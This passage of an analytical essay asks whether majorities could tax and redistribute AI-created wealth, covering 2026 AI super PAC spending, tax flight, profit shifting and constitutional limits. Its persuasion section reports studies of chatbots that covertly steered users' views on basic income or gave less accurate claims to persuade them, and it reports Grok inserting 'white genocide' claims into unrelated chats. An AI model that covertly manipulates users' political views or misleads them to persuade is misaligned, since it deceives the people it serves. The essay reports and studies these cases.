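The model further assumes that the elite can buy unlimited practical power. When Acemoglu and Robinson restrict how much of this power the elite can use in a democracy, democracy does make a lasting difference. Spending limits and independent officials could provide such restrictions. The model also assumes that members of the elite want the same things, but rival companies may spend money against each other.

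Captured democracy appears when political institutions are harder to change than economic ones. An elite that dominates for a few years can cut a tax or weaken unions but may not be able to abolish elections. One of the paper's examples is the American South after the Civil War, where formerly enslaved men won the vote but the planters still owned the land and used their wealth and violence to keep labour cheap. The planters eventually took the vote away from most Black citizens, which shows that an elite that has captured a democracy can go on to restrict the vote itself.

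### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry made its first large attempt to influence a national election in 2026. It worked mainly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

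The money came mainly from two networks that disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national law that would override stricter state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending tracker. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its main funder is Anthropic, according to the tracker's companion page, Citation Needed's *Public First*. The company gave $20 million to the network's parent organisation, and its staff gave over $3 million to the super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei. Anthropic stipulated that its own donation could not pay for election campaigns, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

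| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on AI regulation | Lighter, national | Stronger |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Share spent supporting Republicans | 50% | 28% |

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate, one backing him and the other opposing him. Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. His side, including other groups that favour regulation, spent $19 million on the race, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and no sizeable support from AI companies. Lasher then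 promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, so Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores without changing how the district's representative was likely to vote on AI.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Calvin is not neutral, and Bores also had millions of dollars of supportive advertising, so it is unclear how much of his rise came from backlash.

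The industry became cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent about $5 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost.

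Overall win rates make the spending look more effective, because committees like to back candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake's candidates won 86 of 93 races, including all 74 in which they had been clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. In the first twelve competitive general-election races with a result, the side that AI or crypto money supported lost nine (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of that money came from crypto.

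A few bets did succeed. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 opposing a Republican congressman, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. The result was a victory for the part of the industry that wants regulation, and its rivals probably did not welcome it.

#### Why the money achieved so little

Leading the Future's preferred candidates had a bad year. Half of its spending supported Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres. On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) reports that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight campaigns for that message, so it has an interest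 in the message's success.

The importance of this anger is easy to overstate. Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but, as Rogelberg notes, it still ranked only 29th out of 39. Many people who voted for a Democrat would have done so without any advertisements about AI.

The election is decent evidence that money can't easily force unpopular candidates on voters who are paying attention. It is weaker evidence about redistribution, because a heavy tax on AI wealth was not close to becoming law and the donors had much less to lose than in the model of captured democracy. The industry spent $79 million nationwide, about a fifth of the $378 million that billionaires spent against the Californian tax, when some of them faced bills in the billions. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect spending to rise with the stakes in this way.

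Money can also influence politicians without changing who wins. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these committees are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. This influence could be large without showing up in election results, because nobody can count the bills that politicians never introduced. The committees' poor record in 2026 should make the threat less frightening next time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

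The industry's division over safety rules may not extend to taxes. CBS News reported that committees from both networks opposed progressive candidates in the Illinois primaries who wanted heavier regulation and higher taxes on the wealthy. The sums are uncertain, because Citation Needed lists no Public First spending against any Democrat. The committees may also have objected more to the candidates' views on regulation than to their views on tax. But all AI owners would pay a tax on AI wealth, whatever they think about safety testing, so they have a reason to unite against it.

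The donors have so far put only a small part of what they could afford into elections. The two networks said they had raised more than $200 million by early July, according to CNBC (2026), and much of that was not spent on congressional races. An elite with trillions of dollars could easily spend a hundred times as much. But television viewers can watch only so many advertisements, and the second hundred probably change fewer minds than the first.

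### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's particular doubts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

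The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted people's views by nearly 12 points on average compared with a control group, a large effect for conversations that typically lasted nine minutes. This doesn't mean that 12% of voters would change sides, because someone who moves from 90 to 78 still agrees with the original position. A 12-point shift changes the side only of people who start near the middle, such as someone who moves from 55 to 43.

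When the researchers contacted people again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. A campaign that wanted the full effect would therefore need to hold its conversations close to polling day or repeat them.

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, and each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, which should ease some of the fear that AI will be used to exploit each voter's weaknesses.

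The information the models gave was often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. It would be easy to mislead voters in this way about how much damage a tax on AI would do.

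Persuading people to support a candidate is harder than persuading them on an obscure issue, at least in the United States. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot about the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The same method moved opposing voters by around 10 points in Canada and Poland. Voters would probably have firmer opinions on a tax on AI companies than on an obscure issue, but less firm than their opinions of Trump.

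#### What happens outside a survey

All these experiments paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot meant to persuade them. In ordinary life, people ask chatbots for recipes and help with spreadsheets. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own assistant and gave it to registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving people a month to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

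For one group, the assistant secretly argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of their members also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the results are treated as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

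The main obstacle was getting the subject into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added suggested questions and economic news to the assistant, and the figure rose to 60%. Even if the whole effect came from those 60%, it would be only about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

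Basic income is unusually close to what an AI-era majority might vote on, so it matters which way people were persuaded. Hidden persuasion did more to win over opponents of a basic income than to put off supporters, partly because the assistant could more easily slip in an argument in favour. Open conversation did the opposite, moving supporters 0.42 standard deviations away from the policy and opponents only 0.22 towards it. An owner who wanted to weaken support for redistribution would therefore do much better with open argument, which people can recognise and regulators can see.

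However, eight weeks of evidence from before any mass job loss may be a poor guide to what would happen after it. Few people now raise basic income with a chatbot, so a biased assistant has few chances to discuss it. Someone who had just lost a job might ask about benefits, taxes and politics every day, which would give the assistant many more chances for hidden persuasion. People might also hold firmer opinions by then, but in the experiment the strength of people's initial views made no difference to how far hidden persuasion moved them.

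Small effects can also decide a close vote. In a two-way contest, moving 1% of voters to the other side changes the margin by 2 points, and California's ban on new wealth taxes was ahead by only 2.6 points. Against a 70% majority, the same shift would not change the result. Hidden persuasion as strong as Velez and colleagues measured could therefore help an elite whose support was already near 50%, but not one opposed by a large majority.

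### If both sides have the same tools

Unions, charities and left-wing parties can use chatbots to persuade voters too. A party that wanted to tax AI companies would not need those companies' best models to argue its case. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger and more expensive version of GPT-4o. They estimate that ten times more computing power adds only about 1.6 points.

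Unions and companies can both use persuasive AI, but the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that an audience is harder to get. A union can build an excellent chatbot and find that only its own members talk to it. A company whose assistant people already use every day for work, shopping and correspondence can change the instructions behind millions of conversations at once.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. The episode showed how easily a change to a chatbot's behaviour can reach its users, and how quickly they notice a clumsy change. Users would find it much harder to spot a bias in the sources an assistant recommends or in which objection to a tax it mentions first.

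Competition gives users some protection, because they can switch away from an obviously biased assistant and rival companies gain by exposing it. This works best on questions that divide the companies' owners. If a user suspects that an American assistant is biased against a tax on AI companies, the alternatives may come from other companies that would have to pay it. Models with downloadable weights are another option, because people can run them without the developer's continuing control, but most people use whatever assistant came with their phone or job.

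Even then, the owners might not all push for the same policy. Velez and colleagues note that Altman chairs a non-profit that studies basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI. An AI company might sincerely favour payments to the public but prefer that someone else fund them, for instance through a sales tax. Owners may therefore benefit most if an assistant changes which tax people want, since a majority could win payments funded by a sales tax and leave the owners' fortunes untouched.

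Governments could require companies to disclose the political instructions they give their AI assistants and to let outside researchers test the assistants for bias. Such testing is practical because researchers can ask an assistant the same question about a wealth tax thousands of times and compare its answers with those of other models. The companies lobby the legislatures that would have to pass these rules. Passing them would be easier while the industry is still divided and still losing the elections it spends money on.

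## Could a majority's tax be collected?

Even if a majority votes a tax on AI wealth into law, the government may not be able to collect it. The owners can still leave the country, book their profits elsewhere, dispute what their companies are worth or ask a court to strike the law down.

### Owners who leave

Most countries tax the people who live there, so a billionaire can avoid a wealth tax by moving. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) uses Swedish and Danish records of wealth and emigration to measure how often this happens. After Sweden unexpectedly scrapped its wealth tax in the mid-2000s, wealthy people became 30% less likely to leave. Few had been leaving, so the effect on their numbers was small. Raising a wealth tax by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run.

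When business owners emigrated, employment in their firms fell by 33%, mainly because some of the firms closed. But other Swedish firms absorbed 45% of the closed ones, and the workers' lasting losses were limited. The departures caused by an extra percentage point of wealth tax cut total employment in the economy by 0.02%.

The government lost more revenue from people who stayed than from people who left. Of each extra dollar the tax would have raised if nobody had reacted, the government lost 22 cents to migration and another 54 cents because people saved less, rearranged their assets or hid them. It kept about 24 cents, so the tax did raise money, but far less than the rate multiplied by the wealth.

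Norway's experience was worse. In 2022 it raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and increased its tax on dividends. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol 2025) found that the share of very wealthy households emigrating each year rose from 0.2% to more than 2%. In the paper's long-run model, wealth tax revenue falls by over 80%, mostly because of these departures, although national output falls by only 1.3%. The 80% figure could be too high, because the model's estimate of how readily people move comes from the year of the reform, when some owners who would have left later anyway may have hurried to leave.

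People move more easily within a country than between countries. The California Budget & Policy Center cites studies of Spain and Switzerland, where wealth taxes vary by region. A one-percentage-point difference in the tax rate changed the number of affected taxpayers by 8% to 10%, though some of the Spanish moves may have happened only on paper. An AI-enriched elite could therefore escape a California tax much more easily than a federal one.

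American owners also can't escape tax just by moving to Monaco, because the United States, unlike most countries, taxes its citizens wherever they live. They would have to give up their citizenship, and the law then taxes many wealthy people who do so as if they had sold everything they own. Other countries could copy this. In Blandhol's model, a tax of 1% on the market value of a departing owner's firm reduces emigration, especially among the most productive owners, and the wealth tax reform then raises output slightly.

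#### Can a government promise to tax only once?

The dispute over revenue from California's Proposition 40, the billionaire tax that voters rejected, was largely about whether owners would believe a promise not to repeat the tax. Boll, Saez and Zucman argue in *California Billionaires* (2026) that a one-time tax gives nobody a lasting reason to stay away, so if no second tax follows, some who leave will return and new fortunes will replace those of the rest. Saez advised the measure's drafters without pay.

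Researchers at the Hoover Institution argue that a state that has taxed wealth once can't credibly promise not to do it again. In *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, they ran 100,000 simulations, and California lost money in 71% of them. David Gamage, who helped write the measure, told CPA Practice Advisor in *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?* that people had also predicted an exodus from Massachusetts and Washington, but that both states' taxes on the rich had raised more than expected. Those taxes were on income and capital gains, so a founder who sells no shares doesn't pay them.

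Hoover's point about credibility would matter more in an AI economy. People who had lost their wages would need money every year, so owners would be right to expect the tax to return. Still, Boll and colleagues estimate that even an annual Californian wealth tax would raise substantial revenue after allowing for departures.

### Profits that move without the company

A company can move its profits abroad while its staff, customers and data centres stay where they are. Suppose an American AI company makes $10 billion in profit a year and the tax rate at home is 25%. It transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% rate, then pays the subsidiary $8 billion a year to use them. That leaves $2 billion of profit at home, so the company pays $0.5 billion in tax at home and $0.4 billion abroad, instead of $2.5 billion at home.

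Tax authorities try to prevent this by requiring the fee to match what unrelated companies would charge each other. That works for steel, which has a market price, but it works badly for a frontier AI model because few unrelated companies trade anything comparable.

A global minimum tax limits the gain from shifting profits. Under rules that about 140 countries agreed to in 2021, companies with revenues above €750 million should pay at least 15% wherever they book their profits. In the example, this raises the subsidiary's tax from $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion and the company's total to $1.7 billion. But if voters raised the home rate to 60%, the company would owe $6 billion without the subsidiary and $2.4 billion with it. A 15% minimum therefore does little to stop companies from avoiding the very high rates that a majority might want.

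The extra money also tends to go to the countries where companies book their profits, because a low-tax country can collect the top-up itself. Money that Ireland collects, for example, would not go to workers in Ohio or Manila who lost their jobs to AI. Ireland expects the minimum tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

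The participating countries weakened the agreement in January 2026 by exempting groups with American parent companies from the rules that let one country tax profits undertaxed in another. Ireland can still collect its own top-up tax from these groups, but France can't make up the difference if a tax haven declines to collect one.

Governments at least have better information than they used to. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the tax negotiations, reviewed 142 jurisdictions for *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026). The OECD's reporting standard requires the largest multinationals to tell tax authorities where they earn income, pay tax and do business. A tax authority can use these reports to spot profits in a country where a company employs hardly anyone, but it still needs the legal right to tax those profits.

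### Putting a price on an AI fortune

An income tax avoids the problem of valuing a company, but it misses most of what AI's owners gain. Most of their wealth is in shares that have risen in price, and the law taxes the rise only when they sell. Boll and colleagues studied four of California's richest people, Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Between 2019 and 2025 the four became $723 billion richer and realised $11.8 billion of capital gains, or 1.6% of the increase. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin paid no Californian income tax on their wealth in Google's parent company, Alphabet.

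This is a problem because voters prefer income taxes to other taxes on the rich. In 2026, Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted a higher rate for millionaires (Associated Press, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, ABC News, 2026). A surgeon who earns $2 million would pay these taxes in full, but a founder whose shares rise by $20 billion may pay almost nothing.

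A wealth tax covers the founder's gains, but the government has to value everything the founder owns. Publicly traded shares are easy to value because large shareholders have to report their holdings and the market sets the price. Such shares made up 65% of Californian billionaires' wealth at the end of 2025.

Private companies are harder to value. Investors valued Anthropic, still private, at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in late May. Someone with 1% of the company would have owed $190 million under a 5% tax in February and about $480 million in May. Norway values unlisted shares at book value, which averaged about 70% of market value in 2021. Proposition 40 included a formula that added 7.5 years of average profits to book value, and the Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* warned that the result could exceed what a business was worth. The same formula could easily undervalue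 AI companies, which may lose money for years while their value soars. The measure therefore also drew on the prices recent investors had paid.

Some governments have avoided the difficulty by exempting private businesses. Sweden exempted them entirely if the taxpayer owned more than 25%, which would have covered many founders. Twelve OECD countries taxed wealth in 1990 and four do now. Hoover attributes the decline to high administrative costs and easy avoidance, while Boll and colleagues call the exemption for owner-managed businesses the main weakness of the European taxes. Both can be right, since a large exemption lets people avoid the tax by moving money into exempt businesses, and officials then collect less for the same work.

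A government could avoid most valuation disputes by collecting shares instead of cash. Under a 5% tax, an owner of 100 million shares would hand over 5 million, whatever they were worth. Founders with valuable shares and little cash could pay without selling. The state would own part of the company, so this would be as much a form of public ownership as a tax.

### What American courts might strike down

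The US Constitution makes a national wealth tax legally risky. It requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states according to population. Suppose two states have 10 million people each, but rich residents own $1 trillion in one and $50 billion in the other. A direct tax that raised $20 billion from the two states would have to take $10 billion from each. The rate would be 1% in the first state and 20% in the second, which no legislature would propose.

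Lawyers disagree about whether a wealth tax is a direct tax, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on a modern one. In 1895 it struck down a national income tax as an unapportioned direct tax. The Sixteenth Amendment exempted income taxes from apportionment, but not until 1913.

The amendment covers "incomes", but the Supreme Court has not decided whether a rise in the price of unsold shares is income. It came close in *Moore v. United States* (2024), a case about a tax on profits that foreign companies had earned but not paid out to their American shareholders. The Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two because the companies themselves had received the income. The majority said its decision did not settle whether Congress could tax wealth or unsold gains. Four of the nine justices indicated in separate opinions that income must be realised before Congress can tax it under the amendment.

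A majority could respond with another constitutional amendment, but thirteen states would be enough to block it. The majority could also choose taxes with less legal risk. Congress can tax corporate profits and sales of AI services without dividing the tax among the states by population. A corporate tax also reaches a founder's share of the profits even if the company pays no dividend, although it misses any rise in the share price based on expected future profits.

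The rule about direct taxes binds only Congress, so American states can tax wealth without following it, but they face other limits. The U.S. Constitution's Commerce Clause allows a state to tax only a fair portion of interstate business. Hoover argued that Proposition 40 broke this rule because it began by assigning a resident's entire worldwide fortune to California. Opponents would also have challenged its backdated residency test, though courts have upheld many retroactive taxes. California's own constitution is now an obstacle too. Proposition 42's ban covers financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property, as Yu and colleagues report. An AI fortune consists mainly of these assets.

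### Which AI assets are tied to a place?

Boix expects people with mobile assets to accept democracy more readily. For example, a factory owner might make $100 million a year at home but be able to make $80 million abroad, after foreign taxes and the cost of moving. The majority can take up to $20 million before the owner leaves, and that limit is part of why the owner can tolerate democracy. A landowner with the same income can't move the fields, so the majority could take nearly all of that income, which gives the landowner good reason to fear elections.

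AI companies own some of the most mobile assets in the world and some of the least.

| Asset | Can it move? | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Within hours, as a file | They need chips to run on, and governments can restrict exports |
| Intellectual property | By signing a contract | The home country can tax the transfer |
| A company's legal home | Yes, with legal work | The home country can keep treating it as domestic |
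| Chips | By air or sea | They need a building, cooling and power, and may need an export licence |
| Data-centre buildings and power connections | No | Owners can still build the next ones elsewhere |
| Customers | No | A company must accept a country's laws to sell there openly |

An AI company's mobile assets depend on immobile ones. It can move its model to Bermuda, but it needs a large power supply to run the model and customers who can afford it. California already bases corporate tax on where customers are. If Tesla makes 20% of its American sales there, it pays Californian corporate tax on 20% of its American profits, even though Elon Musk lives in Texas. A founder who leaves California doesn't change that tax or the property tax on a data centre there.

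Assets will also become harder to hide if most income eventually goes to the owners of hardware, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts. Officials can count data centres, and electricity meters already record the power they use. But land and other natural resources currently earn less than 5% of national income, so a tax on them alone couldn't support a population without wages. A high tax on existing data centres would also lead companies to build new ones abroad, unless other countries taxed them too.

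### How each way of sharing the wealth can fail

How a state raises money and what people receive are separate decisions. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, leave aside the first and compare options for the second, ordered by how much control people gain over the capital that produces the income. With a universal basic income, people receive cash and can influence companies only by voting for governments that tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can pay out the dividends. With universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly.

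| Policy | How it can fail | What the payments depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Profit tax and cash payments | Companies book profits abroad | Later governments keeping the tax and the payments |
| Wealth tax and cash payments | Owners leave, undervalue their assets or win in court | The same |
| Tax on AI use and cash payments | AI services become cheap, or users switch to untaxed ones | The same |
| Tax or permits for chips and robots, and cash payments | Companies build in another country | The same |
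| Sovereign wealth fund | The government spends the money or companies pay no dividends | Public ownership and a government willing to pay |
| Universal basic capital | People sell their shares or companies pay no dividends | Each citizen's own property rights |

#### Taxes that fund cash payments

A tax on AI use raises a shrinking share of income over time, and companies could reduce what they owe by charging a low price for the AI and a high price for something bundled with it. A profit tax would cover the profit from both, but companies could still move that profit abroad.

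A government can make avoidance harder by charging companies before they build the hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a proposal by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to make them, and use the revenue to fund a "Citizen's Dividend". A company that had paid for its permits couldn't escape the charge by moving its profits later. But the plan relies on countries agreeing to a cap and on inspectors watching the zones where companies may build.

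All these taxes leave people dependent on later governments. A tax law normally stays in force until it is repealed, but opponents need to win only once to repeal it. They can also shrink the share of capital income that people receive without appearing to cut payments. If cash payments start at 25% of capital income and rise by 3% a year while capital income grows by 20%, they fall to about 5% of it after ten years. The owners of capital would have a strong reason to lobby for this slower increase.

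#### Public funds and personal shares

A sovereign wealth fund partly solves the problem of companies moving to avoid tax. Trammell and Ho point out that a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves, so a firm that relocated from California to Singapore would still owe the fund its share of the dividends. Citizens who owned shares themselves would have the same protection and wouldn't need the state to pass the money on.

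The weakness of a publicly owned fund is that politicians can cut its payments, even popular ones. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and many residents regard it as theirs by right. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto and ruled that the dividend needs approval in the budget every year, like other spending.

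Universal basic capital gives people property, which a government can't cancel as easily as a yearly payment. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, but that rule also protects the current owners of AI companies. A government that wanted to give citizens shares in those companies would have to buy them, bargain for them, or tax the owners and risk a legal challenge over direct taxes. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, suggest that companies receiving large public grants, computing power or contracts should hand over 1% to 5% of their equity. This is easier to defend in court, but would leave at least 95% of the shares with their present owners.

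Citizens who could sell their shares might do so in a bad month and have nothing afterwards, and the wealth would become concentrated again. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* therefore argues that people shouldn't be able to sell or accumulate shares. A person who can't sell a share can benefit only from its dividends, and AI companies pay very little in dividends. Between 2019 and 2025, the companies behind the four Californian fortunes paid out just 3.7% of those owners' share of profits after corporate tax. If Americans collectively owned half of a company that made $100 billion in profit and paid out 3.7% of it, each of them would receive about $5 a year, or nearly $150 if the company paid out everything.

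Citizens who owned shares would therefore need either rules that forced companies to pay dividends or enough votes to demand them. Founders often keep control through shares with extra votes, so giving citizens non-voting shares wouldn't be enough. Owners could also put their next invention in a new company that citizens had no stake in. A one-time grant would slowly lose value unless the law added new companies to it, which would again require a majority.

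Trammell and Ho also consider letting citizens switch off some of the machines they own. This would give citizens something like the power to strike, which ordinary shares do not. They acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly. They also warn against assuming that cash payments must collapse without such power, since every developed country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

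### People with no vote where the wealth is

Even a perfect American tax would leave out most of the people whom AI might impoverish. The leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, and China doesn't hold free elections. A displaced accountant in Nairobi can vote for a Kenyan government that promises to tax AI, but that government would have no authority over the companies' owners.

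If people in a country used to earn 100 for work that foreign AI now does for 60, that 60 leaves the country. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that inequality at home may even fall, because the winners live elsewhere. A government that tracked only its own Gini coefficient might not notice that its people had become much poorer.

Such a government can still tax what happens on its territory. It could tax foreign companies for selling AI services to its residents, or claim a share of their profits based on sales, as California does within the United States. If a company earned 5% of its revenue from customers in Brazil, Brazil would tax 5% of the company's worldwide profit. Syed and colleagues propose a version for AI, a "deployment nexus" that links tax rights to where people use a system and where it earns revenue. Nobody has tried this design. A tax based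 on sales would also raise little in a country whose residents have lost their incomes and can't buy much.

Most tax treaties would make such a tax hard to collect, because they let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there. Companies have for years earned billions in countries where they have no office. The OECD spent years on a plan to let the countries where customers live tax some of these profits, but it stalled, largely because it needed American support. Participating countries have now asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. They are still deciding how to negotiate.

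Poorer countries hope for more from the United Nations, where governments are negotiating a convention on international tax. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, calls the convention the biggest change to global tax rules in history (*UN tax convention*, 2025), but governments haven't yet agreed on a text. Some governments want it to oblige countries to renegotiate treaties that conflict with it (Law360, *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*). The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, so even a strong convention might not bind the country with the most valuable AI companies.

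A country that acts alone risks retaliation. Canada, a rich democracy of 40 million people, planned to tax the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. It dropped the tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A smaller country whose hospitals and banks ran on American AI would find it harder still to keep such a tax, no matter how large a majority had voted for it.

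## Do democracies stay responsive when the state no longer needs workers?

A government that did collect a large tax on AI would get most of its money from a few companies and very little from its people's work. Elections might go on as before, but some pessimists think the government would gradually stop doing what voters wanted, because voters would have nothing else it needed.

### The leverage argument

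Governments have long needed their people's taxes, work and military service. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need did much to make states responsive. A state that wants skilled workers has to pay for schools, and one that wants a motivated army has reason to give ordinary people political rights. They think this pressure also helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, about two generations after their dictatorships began investing in education and the rule of law.

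States also need people to carry out their orders. An official can apply a harsh rule leniently, and soldiers may refuse to defend a government that mistreats their families.

If a government lets its hospitals decay, sick people work less and pay less tax, nurses go on strike, and ministers may lose the next election. If machines did the work and their output funded the state, ministers would have only the election to worry about.

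But elections alone might keep the state responsive. A politician who needs votes to stay in office has a reason to serve voters even if they aren't productive, and Trammell and Ho point out that developed countries already support many elderly people. Pensioners are an imperfect comparison, because most workers expect to become pensioners and support them partly for that reason. Still, anyone making the leverage argument has to explain both why the state would no longer need workers and why elections would no longer keep it responsive. The two best-known versions of the argument differ on why elections would fail.

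### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations, mainly states and companies, look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would gain little by funding schools if the pupils would never earn a taxable wage.

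Competition between countries could stop even a well-meaning government from sharing the wealth. If one country taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income and another let its companies reinvest the money, the first might fall behind. Voters who feared this might settle for smaller payments.

Drago and Laine also give a historical example of technology changing who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely. They fear AI could concentrate power again, but they accept that incentives don't settle the outcome, because cultures and institutions change slowly.

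Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. They compare this with oil's share of state revenue, which they put at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If an average OECD country's corporate taxes tripled and its other revenue stayed the same, corporate taxes would make up 28% of revenue, close to Norway's figure for oil. Reaching 75% would take a 23-fold rise, or about half that if other revenue fell by half. A rich democracy could therefore come to rely on corporate taxes as much as Norway relies on oil long before it relied on them as much as Saudi Arabia does on oil.

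### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence society partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because institutions can't run without them. AI would remove the second kind of influence and then weaken the first, even if nobody were selfish or sought power.

Governments would adopt AI because it was faster and cheaper than human officials, and because rival countries were using it. Ministers would come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant. Anyone who wanted to check that advice might need another AI system to understand it. Voters would still choose the ministers, but the ministers would approve decisions they couldn't really judge. Protests would also matter less to a state that could predict them and didn't depend on the protesters' cooperation.

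If Drago and Laine are right, spending on schools and benefits should shrink as the state comes to depend on AI income. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls and public services improve, so people could be comfortable and still be unable to change what their government does. Generous payments would therefore be evidence against the first account but not the second. Drago and Laine mostly worry about power going to the people and organisations that control AI, while Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to the AI systems themselves.

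Kulveit and colleagues raise a more direct problem with relying on elections to share AI wealth. Redistribution would make people depend on the state just as it stopped needing their labor and taxes. A government that paid everyone $3,000 a month could threaten to cut the payments, and the recipients would have no taxes to withhold. Winning a share of AI wealth could therefore weaken a majority's power to defend it.

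Nobody can yet test either account on a state that runs on AI. The nearest existing cases are rentier states, such as the big oil exporters.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

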